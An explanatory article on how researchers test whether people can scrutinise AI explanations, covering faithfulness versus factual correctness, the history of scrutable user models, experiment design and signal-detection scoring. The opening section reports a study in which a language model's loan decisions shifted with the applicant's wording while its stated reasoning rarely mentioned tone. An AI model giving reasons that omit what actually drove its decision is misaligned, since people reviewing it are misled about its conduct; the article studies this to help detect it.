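# Testing whether users can scrutinise AI explanations, and whether the explanations must first be shown to be accurate

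## What it means to scrutinise an AI explanation

Many AI systems show a reason for their answers, and in this field whatever they show is called an explanation. An image classifier can mark the part of a scan that most influenced its diagnosis, and a language model can write out the steps that supposedly led to a number. Banks, hospitals and software developers rely on people to scrutinise these explanations, which means examining them and noticing when something is wrong. Researchers have run experiments on whether people can do this since about 2000. The results are hard to interpret unless it is clear what "wrong" means, because an explanation can misdescribe the world, the system that produced it, or both, and still sound sensible.

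### A refused loan

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. One applicant earned $197,930 a year, had a credit score of 743 and a debt-to-income ratio of 12.4%, and asked to borrow $73,937 for a holiday. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model Google released in 2025, rejected the application. The text it generated before its decision contained two reasons: a holiday is a discretionary expense, and borrowing for one suggests poor financial priorities.

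That application was in casual English. The researchers also ran a version in formal English, with the same figures and purpose, and the model approved it. The holiday appeared again in its reasoning, but as a concern outweighed by the applicant's finances.

A single pair like this is weak evidence. The researchers sampled the model's output with some randomness, so a decision could flip with no change in the application. The formal sentence about the holiday also mentions the applicant's family, while the casual one does not. But across 1,490 such pairs, Gemma 3 27B approved the formal version 4.4 percentage points more often, a gap that random flips alone would almost never produce. Where the decision changed, the model's reasoning mentioned tone only 2.4% of the time. The researchers concede that some rewrites probably changed more than the tone.

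Someone at the bank who reads the refusal can ask whether the decision was right, whether the stated reasons are true, and whether those reasons led the model to refuse. They can check the decision against the bank's lending policy and the reasons against the application. The money was for a holiday, as the refusal says, but the charge of poor priorities is hard to reconcile with a credit score of 743. The third question is about the model, and the formal version of the application is evidence against the stated reasons, since the model approved it even though the money was for the same holiday.

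The three questions can have different answers. The table gives invented variations on the loan example. In each, the model refuses the loan and the bank's written policy determines the right decision.

| Policy requires | What led to the refusal | Stated reason | Answer right? | Reason true? | Reason produced the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Holiday purpose | Holiday purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
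| Refusal | Casual wording | Holiday purpose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approval | Holiday purpose | Holiday purpose | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approval | Income misread as $19,793 | Income of $19,793 | No | No | Yes |
| Approval | Casual wording | A missed payment that is not in the file | No | No | No |

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues make the same point in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) about the explanations language models write for their own answers. An explanation can accurately describe what led to a wrong prediction, and it can also be convincing while leaving out what drove the prediction.

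A careful reader could catch the problem in some rows but not in others. The explanation states the misread income, so a reader can find the error by quickly checking the application. When the explanation cites the holiday but casual wording tipped the decision, it contains nothing false for the reader to find. Arcuschin and colleagues detected the effect of tone only by changing the wording and rerunning the model many times.

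### True to the world and true to the model

Factual correctness is whether an explanation's statements about the world are true. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what led the model to its answer. People call an explanation "accurate" in either sense, but the two need separate names because an explanation can be faithful and still be false, as in the case of the misread income.

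Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates what the model did, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or kind of input. The real loan refusal probably falls somewhere in the middle of this scale. The holiday may well have weighed against the applicant, since it appears as a concern in both responses, but the refusal did not mention the wording.

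Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and it varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a layperson may accept a medical rationale in which a doctor would spot flawed reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that plausibility can also be dangerous. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They think this may be the worst case, given the legal consequences.

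Verifiability is how far an explanation lets a person work out whether the answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations help decision-makers only to that extent, and that most tasks allow little verification whatever form the explanation takes. In the loan refusal, an employee can compare the debt ratio in the application with the bank's limit, but no document settles whether a holiday shows poor priorities. Verifiability does not depend on faithfulness, since a worked sum lets anyone check a total however the model arrived at it.

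Trust is an attitude towards the system, while reliance is acting on its answer. A bank employee with a long queue may sign the refusal despite doubting the model, which is reliance without much trust. If the refusal is wrong, signing it is over-reliance. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, notes that the literature often treats explainability, interpretability, understandability and transparency as interchangeable. Two studies that report better "transparency" may therefore have measured quite different things.

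### Highlights, rationales and reasoning traces

Sun's doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), studies the main forms of explanation for language models. Feature highlights mark the parts of the input that mattered most to the answer, such as the word "vacation" in the loan application, usually based on an importance score for each word. Written rationales are free-text reasons, which a system may generate before, after or together with the answer. Reasoning traces are the intermediate text that a language model produces before its answer. The two reasons for refusing the loan come from a reasoning trace.

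The form of an explanation limits how it can fail. A highlight makes no claim about the world, so it can be unfaithful but hardly false. A rationale that the model generates after its answer cannot have caused that answer, though it may still describe the cause correctly. With a reasoning trace, the model computes its answer from the input and the trace together. But Arcuschin and colleagues stress that even a trace the model needs to solve a task can omit something that shaped the answer.

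### Where scrutability came from

The idea of scrutability predates these language models. In the 1990s, Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, was using the word about user models, the information a personalised system holds about each user. Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, imagines a reader, Jane, whose electronic newspaper selects stories for her. If it selects a story because her user model records that she likes Flipper films, she should be able to look up that entry and the evidence for it, such as her ratings of similar films or her orders from an online service. Kay's strongest reason for scrutability was that users should feel in control.

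In teaching software, a student model describes what a student knows. Kay's *Learner Control* calls such a model scrutable if the student can see both its contents and the processes that led to its conclusions. Kay also wanted students to be able to correct the model, partly to answer the complaint that adaptive systems infer too much from too little. She foresaw vocabulary as one obstacle. A student who finds an entry for "minuend" in the model of her mathematics cannot judge it without knowing what the word means.

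In *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency and Proactive Behaviour*, Cheverst, Byun and colleagues (2005) applied the idea to an office system that learned when to switch on a person's fan. The system displayed the if-then rules it had inferred, and the user could override them. Cheverst and colleagues rightly treated scrutability and control as separate dimensions, since a user can control a device without being able to see why it acts as it does.

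Early trials showed that users who are given a way to inspect a system often don't use it or need help to find it. A Sydney teaching system called Tutor adapted its pages to students' answers about their goals and background. In a field trial, 113 students registered, 29% of them explored the adaptation, and 27% of those, roughly nine people, checked what the system had put in or left out. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* (2003) describes a small evaluation of a redesigned version, Tutor3, in which each adapted page linked to an explanation of how it had changed. Of the five participants, three needed help to find the link, one found it alone, and one saw the explanation only because of a browser fault. Most understood the explanation once they reached it. Five people are too few to give a rate, but the researchers' main finding was that scrutability is "quite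 difficult" to support, and they judged their system by whether students could scrutinise it in practice. Scrutability in this sense is the degree to which users can in practice inspect a system's reasons, find what is wrong and say so.

These users had two advantages over the bank employee. Jane knows better than anyone whether she likes Flipper films, but nobody at the bank has that kind of knowledge about whether an applicant will repay. Tutor3's explanation was also faithful by construction because it displayed the rules that selected the text on the page, whereas a language model's reasoning trace is not guaranteed to be faithful.

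### Seven aims of explanation

Recommender systems suggest items such as films or products. Tintarev and Masthoff (2007) listed scrutability as one of seven possible advantages of explaining these suggestions in *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems*. They later defined each advantage as an aim in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*.

| Aim | What the explanation should do |
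|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong |
| Trust | Raise users' confidence in the system |
| Effectiveness | Help users decide well |
| Persuasiveness | Get users to try or buy |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use |

An explanation that serves one aim can harm another. Tintarev and Masthoff tested this with descriptions of films and cameras. Participants rated an item from its explanation, then rated it again after trying it or, in some experiments, reading reviews of it. The closer the two ratings, the better the explanation had prepared them to decide. Explanations tailored to each person's interests made the decisions worse, although people may have liked them more. The researchers had expected these explanations to do best.

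Trust and persuasiveness can also diverge from scrutability. A persuasive explanation makes the bank employee more willing to sign the refusal, and employees are less likely to check a system they trust, whether or not the refusal is right. Scrutability matters most when something is wrong, because then the employee has to notice it and object. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive although its answer was incorrect. An experiment that measured only persuasion would count such a case as a success. Low trust is no better as a measure, because an employee who overturns every refusal catches all the wrong ones but also overturns the right ones.

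### What scrutiny has to deliver

A bank that has employees review a model's decisions before they reach applicants needs that scrutiny to be reliable. Employees should notice when the model has misread an income and not object to sound explanations, and two employees given the same file should reach the same verdict. Scrutiny also needs to be quick, because an explanation saves no work if checking it takes as long as assessing the application from scratch.

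Researchers who test whether people can scrutinise explanations must first decide what to establish about the explanations themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot assess whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer, since a person who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Good results with users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

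The same illustration shows that an unfaithful explanation can be useful, so it is less obvious that faithfulness has to come first. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Yet they also recommend treating a language model's explanations as arguments for people to weigh, and an argument can be sound whatever led the model to produce it. Whether faithfulness has to come first depends largely on what the employee is supposed to find. To test whether employees catch a misread income, the experimenter must first know which statements in the explanation are factually correct. To test whether they notice the influence of casual wording, the experimenter must know whether the explanation shows that influence at all, which is a question of faithfulness that observing employees cannot answer.

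## How to design an experiment that tests scrutiny

To find out whether bank employees catch a misread income, researchers need loan files whose correct decision they already know, explanations with known errors, and a comparison group that works without the explanations. They must also decide whom to test, how to pay them and what to ask. In most of the experiments below, an "inaccurate" explanation contains a false statement or faulty logic. Only tasks that require people to predict or change a system's behaviour help show whether its explanations are faithful.

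### Items with known answers

Researchers who don't know which answers are right can only count how often participants agree with the system. A persuasive explanation raises agreement even when the answer is wrong.

In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) asked 30 people with graduate training to judge whether a classifier had assigned medical abstracts to the right topics, such as surgery or mortality. The researchers could mark the responses because the articles' database records already listed their topics. Moral questions are harder to mark. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a model's verdicts on whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was acceptable. They treated the labels in an existing dataset as correct, but a participant who rejects one of those labels has not clearly made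 a mistake.

The experiment also has to include many wrong answers. If a model decides 95% of loans correctly, an employee who accepts every decision unread scores 95%, and a careful colleague can score at most five points higher. Qu and colleagues therefore gave each participant six right and six wrong topic assignments per condition, without revealing the split. Someone who always agreed, always disagreed or guessed would score 50% on average. Participants agreed about 58% of the time, somewhat more often than the classifier was right.

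This balance makes the test somewhat less realistic. Qu and colleagues note that a good system would be right more often than wrong, and people who see an error once a month may be less watchful than those who see one in every second file. A balanced test is good for measuring whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, but a poor guide to how many errors they would catch at work.

### Planted errors

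Researchers can know that an answer is wrong without knowing which part of the explanation is at fault. A model's own mistake may span several steps, and experts may disagree about which step matters. Researchers therefore often plant one error in a sound explanation.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) did this in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* with GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual questions. They wanted to compare six formats, from a bare answer to a plan followed by its execution, so they kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six. They made 42 flawed solutions from nine of these problems and checked by hand that each contained exactly one intended error, either a miscalculation or a false premise.

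The experiment needs to include sound explanations to measure how often participants report errors that aren't there. Park and colleagues gave each of 800 online workers a single explanation and asked whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Workers said yes to 69% of the explanations with a planted contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. They also said yes to 15.5% of the sound ones. Some of the workers counted in the 39% were therefore probably objecting to something other than the missing step, so that figure shouldn't be read as the share who noticed it. Lim and colleagues reduced this doubt by having participants select the faulty step.

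An edit can also fail to introduce the intended error, or add a second one by accident. Two annotators checked Park and colleagues' altered explanations and confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases, while 3.3% contained an extra error.

A harder problem is that planted errors may not resemble the errors a model makes by itself. When Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models that handle both images and text, missing steps were the most common fault. They were also the fault participants caught least often. An experiment with equal numbers of each error type would therefore probably overstate how well people scrutinise explanations in ordinary use. Researchers can partly correct for this by adding some of the model's own errors, once experts have marked them.

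### Comparison groups

An answer-only condition shows how much people can do with their own knowledge and reading, which researchers might otherwise credit to the explanation. Qu and colleagues' participants judged 63.1% of topic assignments correctly when they saw highlighted sentences and a confidence score. The same people judged 60.0% correctly for a set of articles where they saw only the assigned topic and the abstract, and the difference was not statistically significant. Because guessing gives 50%, the highlights and score would have appeared to help if the study had not included the answer-only condition.

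Some experiments add a group that sees no AI output, which shows whether people would have done just as well alone. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, in a study where participants judged whether a plate of food exceeded a given fat content.

Neither group can rule out that any text, however empty, would have had the same effect as the explanation. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes an example of such an effect from an older experiment by Langer and colleagues at a library photocopier. When a researcher asked to go first to copy a few pages, 60% of people agreed. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed. With a real reason, 94% agreed.

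Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to a mock diet app. Participants used it to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose the salad, compared with four of ten who saw real explanations and four of ten who saw placebo explanations, such as one saying that the app needed certain details because they were necessary for the algorithm. Ten people per group is too few to establish the size of the effect. But without the placebo group, the researchers would have credited the content of the real explanations with a change that the placebo explanations also produced.

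Researchers can show each participant an explanation that belongs to a different item instead of writing empty sentences. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports such an experiment, in which participants estimated the size of a model's error. They were right 45.0% of the time without a written explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with a swapped one, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Swapping keeps length and style similar, which is difficult with empty sentences. It would not work as a placebo for the loan files, though, because a swapped explanation would contain false figures, such as another applicant's income, and anyone who checked would see the mismatch.

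Participants can also improve through practice. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) criticise earlier studies that always showed people a set of images first without explanations and then with them. Any improvement could have come from seeing the images a second time, so Colin and colleagues assigned each participant to only one condition. Lim and colleagues showed each participant the same problem in all six formats, in random order. Randomising the order spreads the benefit of practice evenly across the formats, but someone who had worked out the problem from one format may not have needed the others.

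### Participants and pay

Participants should be able to follow the explanation but not solve the problem unaided. If they can solve it, they can ignore the explanation, and the experiment measures their own knowledge. Sound and flawed explanations look the same to participants who cannot follow them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) met both conditions by giving problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam to high-school graduates, who had studied the subjects but not to that level.

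This choice limits what researchers can conclude about experts. A credit officer can assess a loan without help, so she may catch errors that a novice would miss, or she may never read the explanation. Researchers need to report who took part so that readers can judge to whom the results apply. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020), in *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, reviewed comparative studies and found that the studies did not always report participants' ages, genders and backgrounds, especially when the researchers had recruited online.

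Reading an explanation takes effort, and participants who are paid a flat fee earn the same if they skip it. If the explanation then makes no difference, researchers cannot tell whether it was useless or whether nobody read it. Palod and colleagues paid participants $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. Such a bonus has to reward accepting a right answer as much as rejecting a wrong one, or participants will learn to reject every answer.

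Colin and colleagues screened participants rather than tying pay to performance, and paid a flat $1.40 for five to eight minutes. Participants had to pass a practice round and a quiz on the instructions. During each test, they had to answer one question whose answer was still on the screen. Screening removes careless responses, but it leaves a group more attentive than ordinary users.

Online participants can also use a language model to do the task. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) checked for this by comparing each person's answers with those of language models. A separate cluster of people whose answers were unusually close to the models' would have suggested that they had used one.

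### Four tasks

Researchers can ask participants to do four different things with an explanation.

| Task | What the participant does | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the answer | Accepts or rejects the system's answer | The person reaches the right decision | Whether the person found the actual fault |
| Find the error | Marks the faulty step | The person can locate a fault when told to look | Whether the person would have looked anyway |
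| Predict the model (simulation task) | Says what the model will do on a new input | The person has learnt how the model behaves | Whether the person can tell when the model is wrong |
| Correct the system | Changes something to get a better output | The person can act on what the explanation shows | Whether the person would notice a fault unaided |

Judging the answer is the task closest to the bank employee's job. But an employee who rejects a wrongful refusal because she dislikes its tone gets the same score as one who spots the misread income.

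Asking participants to find the error stops such lucky rejections from counting as successes. Lim and colleagues' participants located 95.5% of the planted errors in plain step-by-step solutions and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound ones. In solutions that set out a plan before executing it, they located 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%. Yet slightly more participants preferred the planned format, 26% against 22%. There were only 50 participants and each judged each format once in this task, so every percentage is based on a few dozen judgements at most. The difference in false alarms could be due to three or four people, though the difference in located errors is large enough to take seriously.

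Simulation tasks test what people have learnt about the model. Colin and colleagues ran three simulation experiments with 1,150 online participants. In one, they trained an image classifier to tell huskies from wolves using photographs in which the background matched the animal, so it relied on snow or grass instead of the animal itself. Participants studied five photographs together with the classifier's answers, and some also saw heat maps of the regions that most influenced each answer. All participants then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs, and repeated the cycle twice.

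The researchers hid the heat maps during the prediction rounds because they reasoned that a map could leak the answer. If a map merely encoded "wolf", participants could predict perfectly without learning anything about the classifier. The researchers also made sure that half the classifier's answers were wrong, so that participants who simply named the animal would score about 50%.

In the final round, participants who had trained without heat maps predicted 62.9% of the answers. Those who had trained with Grad-CAM, one of six heat-map methods in the study, predicted 84.1%. A control group, trained with maps that highlighted whatever was visually striking in each photograph and carried no information about the classifier, reached 61.4%. The improvement therefore came from information about the classifier, not from having a map to look at. The second experiment used leaves from two plant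 families, and three of the six methods gave smaller but reliable gains. In the third, participants predicted when a classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes, and no method helped. Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps showed which part of a photograph the classifier used, such as an ear, but not whether the ear's shape or its width mattered.

Simulation can expose an unfaithful explanation even when all its statements are true. An experimenter could show bank employees the refusal from Gemma 3 27B, with its remarks about holidays, and ask what the model would decide if the applicant had written in formal English. An employee who relied on the explanation would predict another refusal, but the model approved the loan. A low score alone does not show whether the explanation was unfaithful or the employees misunderstood a faithful one.

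Simulation also forces people to attend to the explanation, which everyday decisions do not. Buçinca and colleagues had some participants predict an AI's verdicts on the fat content of meals, while others made the decision themselves with the AI's advice. Both groups saw two kinds of explanation, photographs of similar meals and lists of ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants in the simulation task preferred and trusted the photographs. Those who made their own decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, although they recognised the AI's errors better with the photographs. A designer who relied on opinions from the simulation task would have misjudged which explanations people prefer when making decisions.

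Marek Czarkowski and Judy Kay's studies of Tutor, the Sydney teaching system, were an early direct test of whether people could scrutinise a system and correct it. *A Scrutable Adaptive Hypertext* (2002) describes a version that let students see which parts of their user model had shaped a page and change the model at any time. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* describes the think-aloud study of Tutor3, in which five people played a fictional student called Fred. Because they all had the same profile, the researchers knew exactly what each page should contain.

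A worksheet asked participants to identify text that Tutor3 had added or removed because of Fred's answers. They then had to predict how a sentence would read if Fred wanted to revise rather than learn, and change his profile to check. Most had trouble finding the explanation, and two failed to use it for the prediction. Four changed the profile, and the fifth could not find it. One participant at first worked without the explanation, changing an answer, returning to the page and looking for differences, much as Arcuschin and colleagues reworded loan applications. This revealed the text Tutor3 had added but not the text it had removed.

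These results may be too favourable, because participants thought aloud as they worked. Buçinca and colleagues found that thinking aloud may lead people to make more effort than they otherwise would.

In a correction task, researchers should measure success from the system's records, not from participants' reports. In *Evaluating Three Scrutability and Three Privacy User Privileges*, Kyriacou, Davis and Tiropanis asked 107 students to manage user models gathered from social networks and online shops. 79% of the students believed they had succeeded in importing data into the system, but only 60% had. On two other tasks, more students succeeded than believed they had.

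A participant can correct a statement in a language model's explanation, and the model then runs again with the correction. This is the nearest equivalent to editing a profile page, which a language model doesn't have. If the answer stays the same, the participant may have corrected something irrelevant, or the statement may never have influenced the answer.

### Scrutiny without a prompt

People who can scrutinise a system when told to will not necessarily do so on their own. The five people in the Tutor3 study had a worksheet that instructed them to look for the explanation. Students in the earlier field trial had no such instructions, and only about 8% of those who registered checked what Tutor had included or left out.

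The field trial cannot show how many students should have checked, because nobody had planted errors in Tutor's pages and a student who was content with them had little reason to investigate. Students may also not have thought of checking. Czarkowski and Kay (2006) conclude in *Giving Learners a Real Sense of Control Over Adaptivity* that users expect a system to adapt to them but do not expect to be able to control how.

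There is little evidence on whether people scrutinise language models without being prompted. In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine experienced users of reasoning models said they reviewed reasoning traces sometimes or often. But the researchers had chosen these users for their experience, and self-reports may be inaccurate. Park and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about factual or logical errors, so participants knew what to look for, even though the paper describes the question as a measure of spontaneous scrutiny.

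In a better test, researchers ask participants only for a decision. They plant errors, then record who opens the documents that would reveal them and who objects. Any test in which participants are told to look for errors has to come afterwards, because they cannot forget the instruction. If employees find errors only when told to look, the bank needs to change their routine, but if they miss errors even then, it needs better explanations or training.

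### A specimen design

The following hypothetical experiment tests whether explanations from a current language model help people review its loan decisions. It covers errors about the applicant or the bank's policy, so it tests whether people can scrutinise the explanations for factual correctness, not faithfulness.

The researchers write a ten-page lending policy and a program that applies it. They generate several hundred synthetic applications, each with payslips, bank statements and a credit report, and the program supplies the right decision for each. A language model receives the policy and each application file, and produces a decision with an explanation of about 150 words. Two credit officers independently mark any errors in the explanations. The researchers then select 60 files, and each participant reviews 12 of them.

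| Files | Model's decision | Explanation | Reason for including them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Right | Sound | To count false alarms |
| 2 | Right | One planted error that does not affect the decision | To separate a flawed explanation from a wrong decision |
| 3 | Wrong | One planted error that leads to the decision | To know exactly what participants should find |
| 3 | Wrong | The model's own error | To include faults that nobody designed |

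Palod and colleagues kept half their problems the same for everyone and drew the rest at random. In this experiment, everyone gets the same four files, which makes the groups easy to compare. The other eight vary between participants, so the result does not depend on a few files.

The researchers recruit 600 adults who read financial documents at work but have never worked in lending. Each person has three minutes per file, enough time to check a figure against a payslip but not to apply the whole policy. Everyone completes a practice file and a quiz on the instructions. The researchers also compare participants' answers with those of several language models to look for people who had a model do the work.

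**Conditions.** The experimenter randomly assigns participants to four groups of 150. One group sees only the file and the policy and decides whether to approve the loan. If its members score well above 50%, the files are too easy. The other three groups also see the model's decision. The answer-only group sees nothing more. The placebo group gets a paragraph of about 150 words saying that the model considered the applicant's finances under the bank's policy, without any details. The last group gets the real explanation.

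The three groups that see a decision are told that the model is sometimes wrong, but not how often. Their instructions do not mention errors in explanations. Participants accept or reject each decision and can use a comment box to report anything that looks wrong. The software records which documents they open.

Afterwards, everyone reviews four more files with real explanations, two of which contain a planted error. This time the researchers tell them to mark the faulty sentence or say that the explanation is sound. The researchers can then compare how often people in the real-explanation group reported planted errors before and after being told to look for them.

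**Payment.** Participants receive $15 for about an hour, plus 50 cents for each correct response on the 16 files. In the last four files, a correct response means marking the right sentence or, if the explanation is sound, passing it.

The researchers commit in advance to one main comparison, which is whether the real-explanation group has higher sensitivity than the placebo group. Sensitivity is how well people tell right decisions from wrong ones, regardless of any general tendency to say "right". Because half the decisions are wrong, the percentage of correct judgements can stand in for sensitivity when planning the size of the study. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, about 110 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six points. Groups of 150 leave room for exclusions and for variation between files.

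If the real-explanation group does better than the placebo group, the content of the explanations helped. If the two groups score about the same but both beat the answer-only group, having text to read probably made people more careful. If people with real explanations accept more right and wrong decisions by about the same amount, the explanations have made them more trusting without making them better at scrutiny.

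## How to score users' judgements, and whether language models can stand in for users

The loan experiment produces thousands of accept-or-reject decisions, which the researchers need to turn into a score. Each decision has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the model's answer was right and whether the participant accepted it.

| Model's answer | Participant accepts it | Participant rejects it |
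|---|---|---|
| Right | Hit | Miss |
| Wrong | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The names of the four outcomes come from signal detection theory, which is used to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI advice and treats correct advice as the signal, so a false alarm means accepting a wrong answer. In an error-finding task, the signal is the error, so a false alarm means objecting to a sound explanation. The four outcomes depend on whether the answer is factually correct, not on whether the explanation is faithful.

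### Scoring 90% without reading

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of decisions that are hits or correct rejections. Suppose the bank's model is right about 90 of 100 loans. One employee accepts every answer unread, and a colleague checks the files.

| | Accepts everything | Checks the files |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted (hit rate) | 90 of 90 (100%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Wrong decisions accepted (false-alarm rate) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
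| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Accepted decisions that are wrong (false trust) | 10% | 2.4% |

By accuracy, the first employee is slightly better, although she let every error through.

Palod and colleagues measure false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This measure distinguishes the two employees, but it also depends on how often the model errs. If half the model's decisions were wrong and the careful employee worked as before, she would accept 45 of the 50 right decisions and 10 of the 50 wrong ones, and her false trust would rise from 2.4% to 18%. False trust is therefore comparable between two experiments only if both had the same proportion of wrong answers. An employee can also get her false trust close to zero by accepting only a handful of the safest loans and rejecting the rest.

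### Sensitivity and response bias

The hit rate is calculated only from right answers and the false-alarm rate only from wrong ones, so neither changes just because the test contains more errors. Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that the participant finds each answer convincing to some degree and accepts every answer above some threshold. Right answers are more convincing on average, but some wrong answers are more convincing than some right ones.

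Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. Researchers estimate it from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The careful employee's hit rate of 90% becomes 1.28 and her false-alarm rate of 20% becomes −0.84, so her d′ is 2.12. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero. The formula assumes that impressions vary by the same amount for right and wrong answers, an assumption that researchers seldom check when each person makes only a few judgements.

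Response bias is where the participant sets the threshold. Berger and colleagues measure it as

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A negative c means that a person leans towards accepting, and a positive c means that they lean towards rejecting. The careful employee's c is −0.22. Some researchers instead report β, for which 1 is neutral, so readers have to check which index a paper uses.

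The formulas fail for the employee who accepts everything, because z of 100% is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction. It adds half to the number of hits and one to the number of right answers, and does the same for false alarms and wrong answers. This works well when a test has as many right answers as wrong ones, since the employee who accepts everything then gets a d′ of zero. With 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, however, her corrected rates are 99.5% and 95.5%, and her d′ is 0.85. This looks like a modest ability to detect errors, but it comes entirely from the correction.

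### Five ways of presenting an exam answer

Palod and colleagues ran a balanced test of this kind in their study of high-school graduates. The problems came from JEE-Bench, a collection of mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, had produced the answers. Each participant saw eight of them, four right and four wrong, in one of five conditions with 25 people each:

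- the answer only
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of that trace, written by GPT-4o-mini
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, argued afterwards that the answer was correct
- the answer with a dual explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 argued both for and against it

For each problem, participants first said whether they knew how to solve it, and those who claimed to know gave their own answer before seeing R1's. All participants then judged whether R1's answer was correct. Those who had seen an explanation also said whether it had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer.

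The paper does not report d′, but it gives the hit rate (which it calls recall) and the accuracy for each condition. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate. With the answer only, accuracy was 53.8% and the hit rate was 60.9%, so the correct-rejection rate was 46.7% and the false-alarm rate was 53.3%. The same calculation for the other conditions gives these results.

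| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 56.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% | 0.58 | −0.42 |

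The paper also reports a second set of acceptance rates, which differ slightly, apparently because they include a few more participants. These rates give a d′ of 0.16 for the answer only, 0.57 for the trace and 0.54 for the dual explanation, and the order of the five conditions stays the same.

None of these scores is good. Guessing gives 50%, and the best two conditions reached 60%.

### Did only the dual explanation help?

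In Palod and colleagues' study, people's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was as high with the trace as with the dual explanation. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw the trace accepted about 15 more of every 100 right answers and only two more of every 100 wrong ones. If the trace had merely been persuasive, both numbers should have risen by similar amounts. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the dual explanation improves sensitivity. Their figures do not support the second claim.

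The paper supports its claim by stating that only the dual explanation led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did. But the summary also did both, by a smaller margin.

False trust shows the same problem. The paper's introduction says that traces and one-sided explanations increased it, but false trust was highest, at 47.3%, when participants saw only the answer. It was 43.9% with the one-sided explanation, 43.6% with the summary, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the dual explanation. In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute the answer-only result to participants' limited knowledge, which is plausible. When half the answers are wrong, people who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will have a false trust of about 50%, however many they accept.

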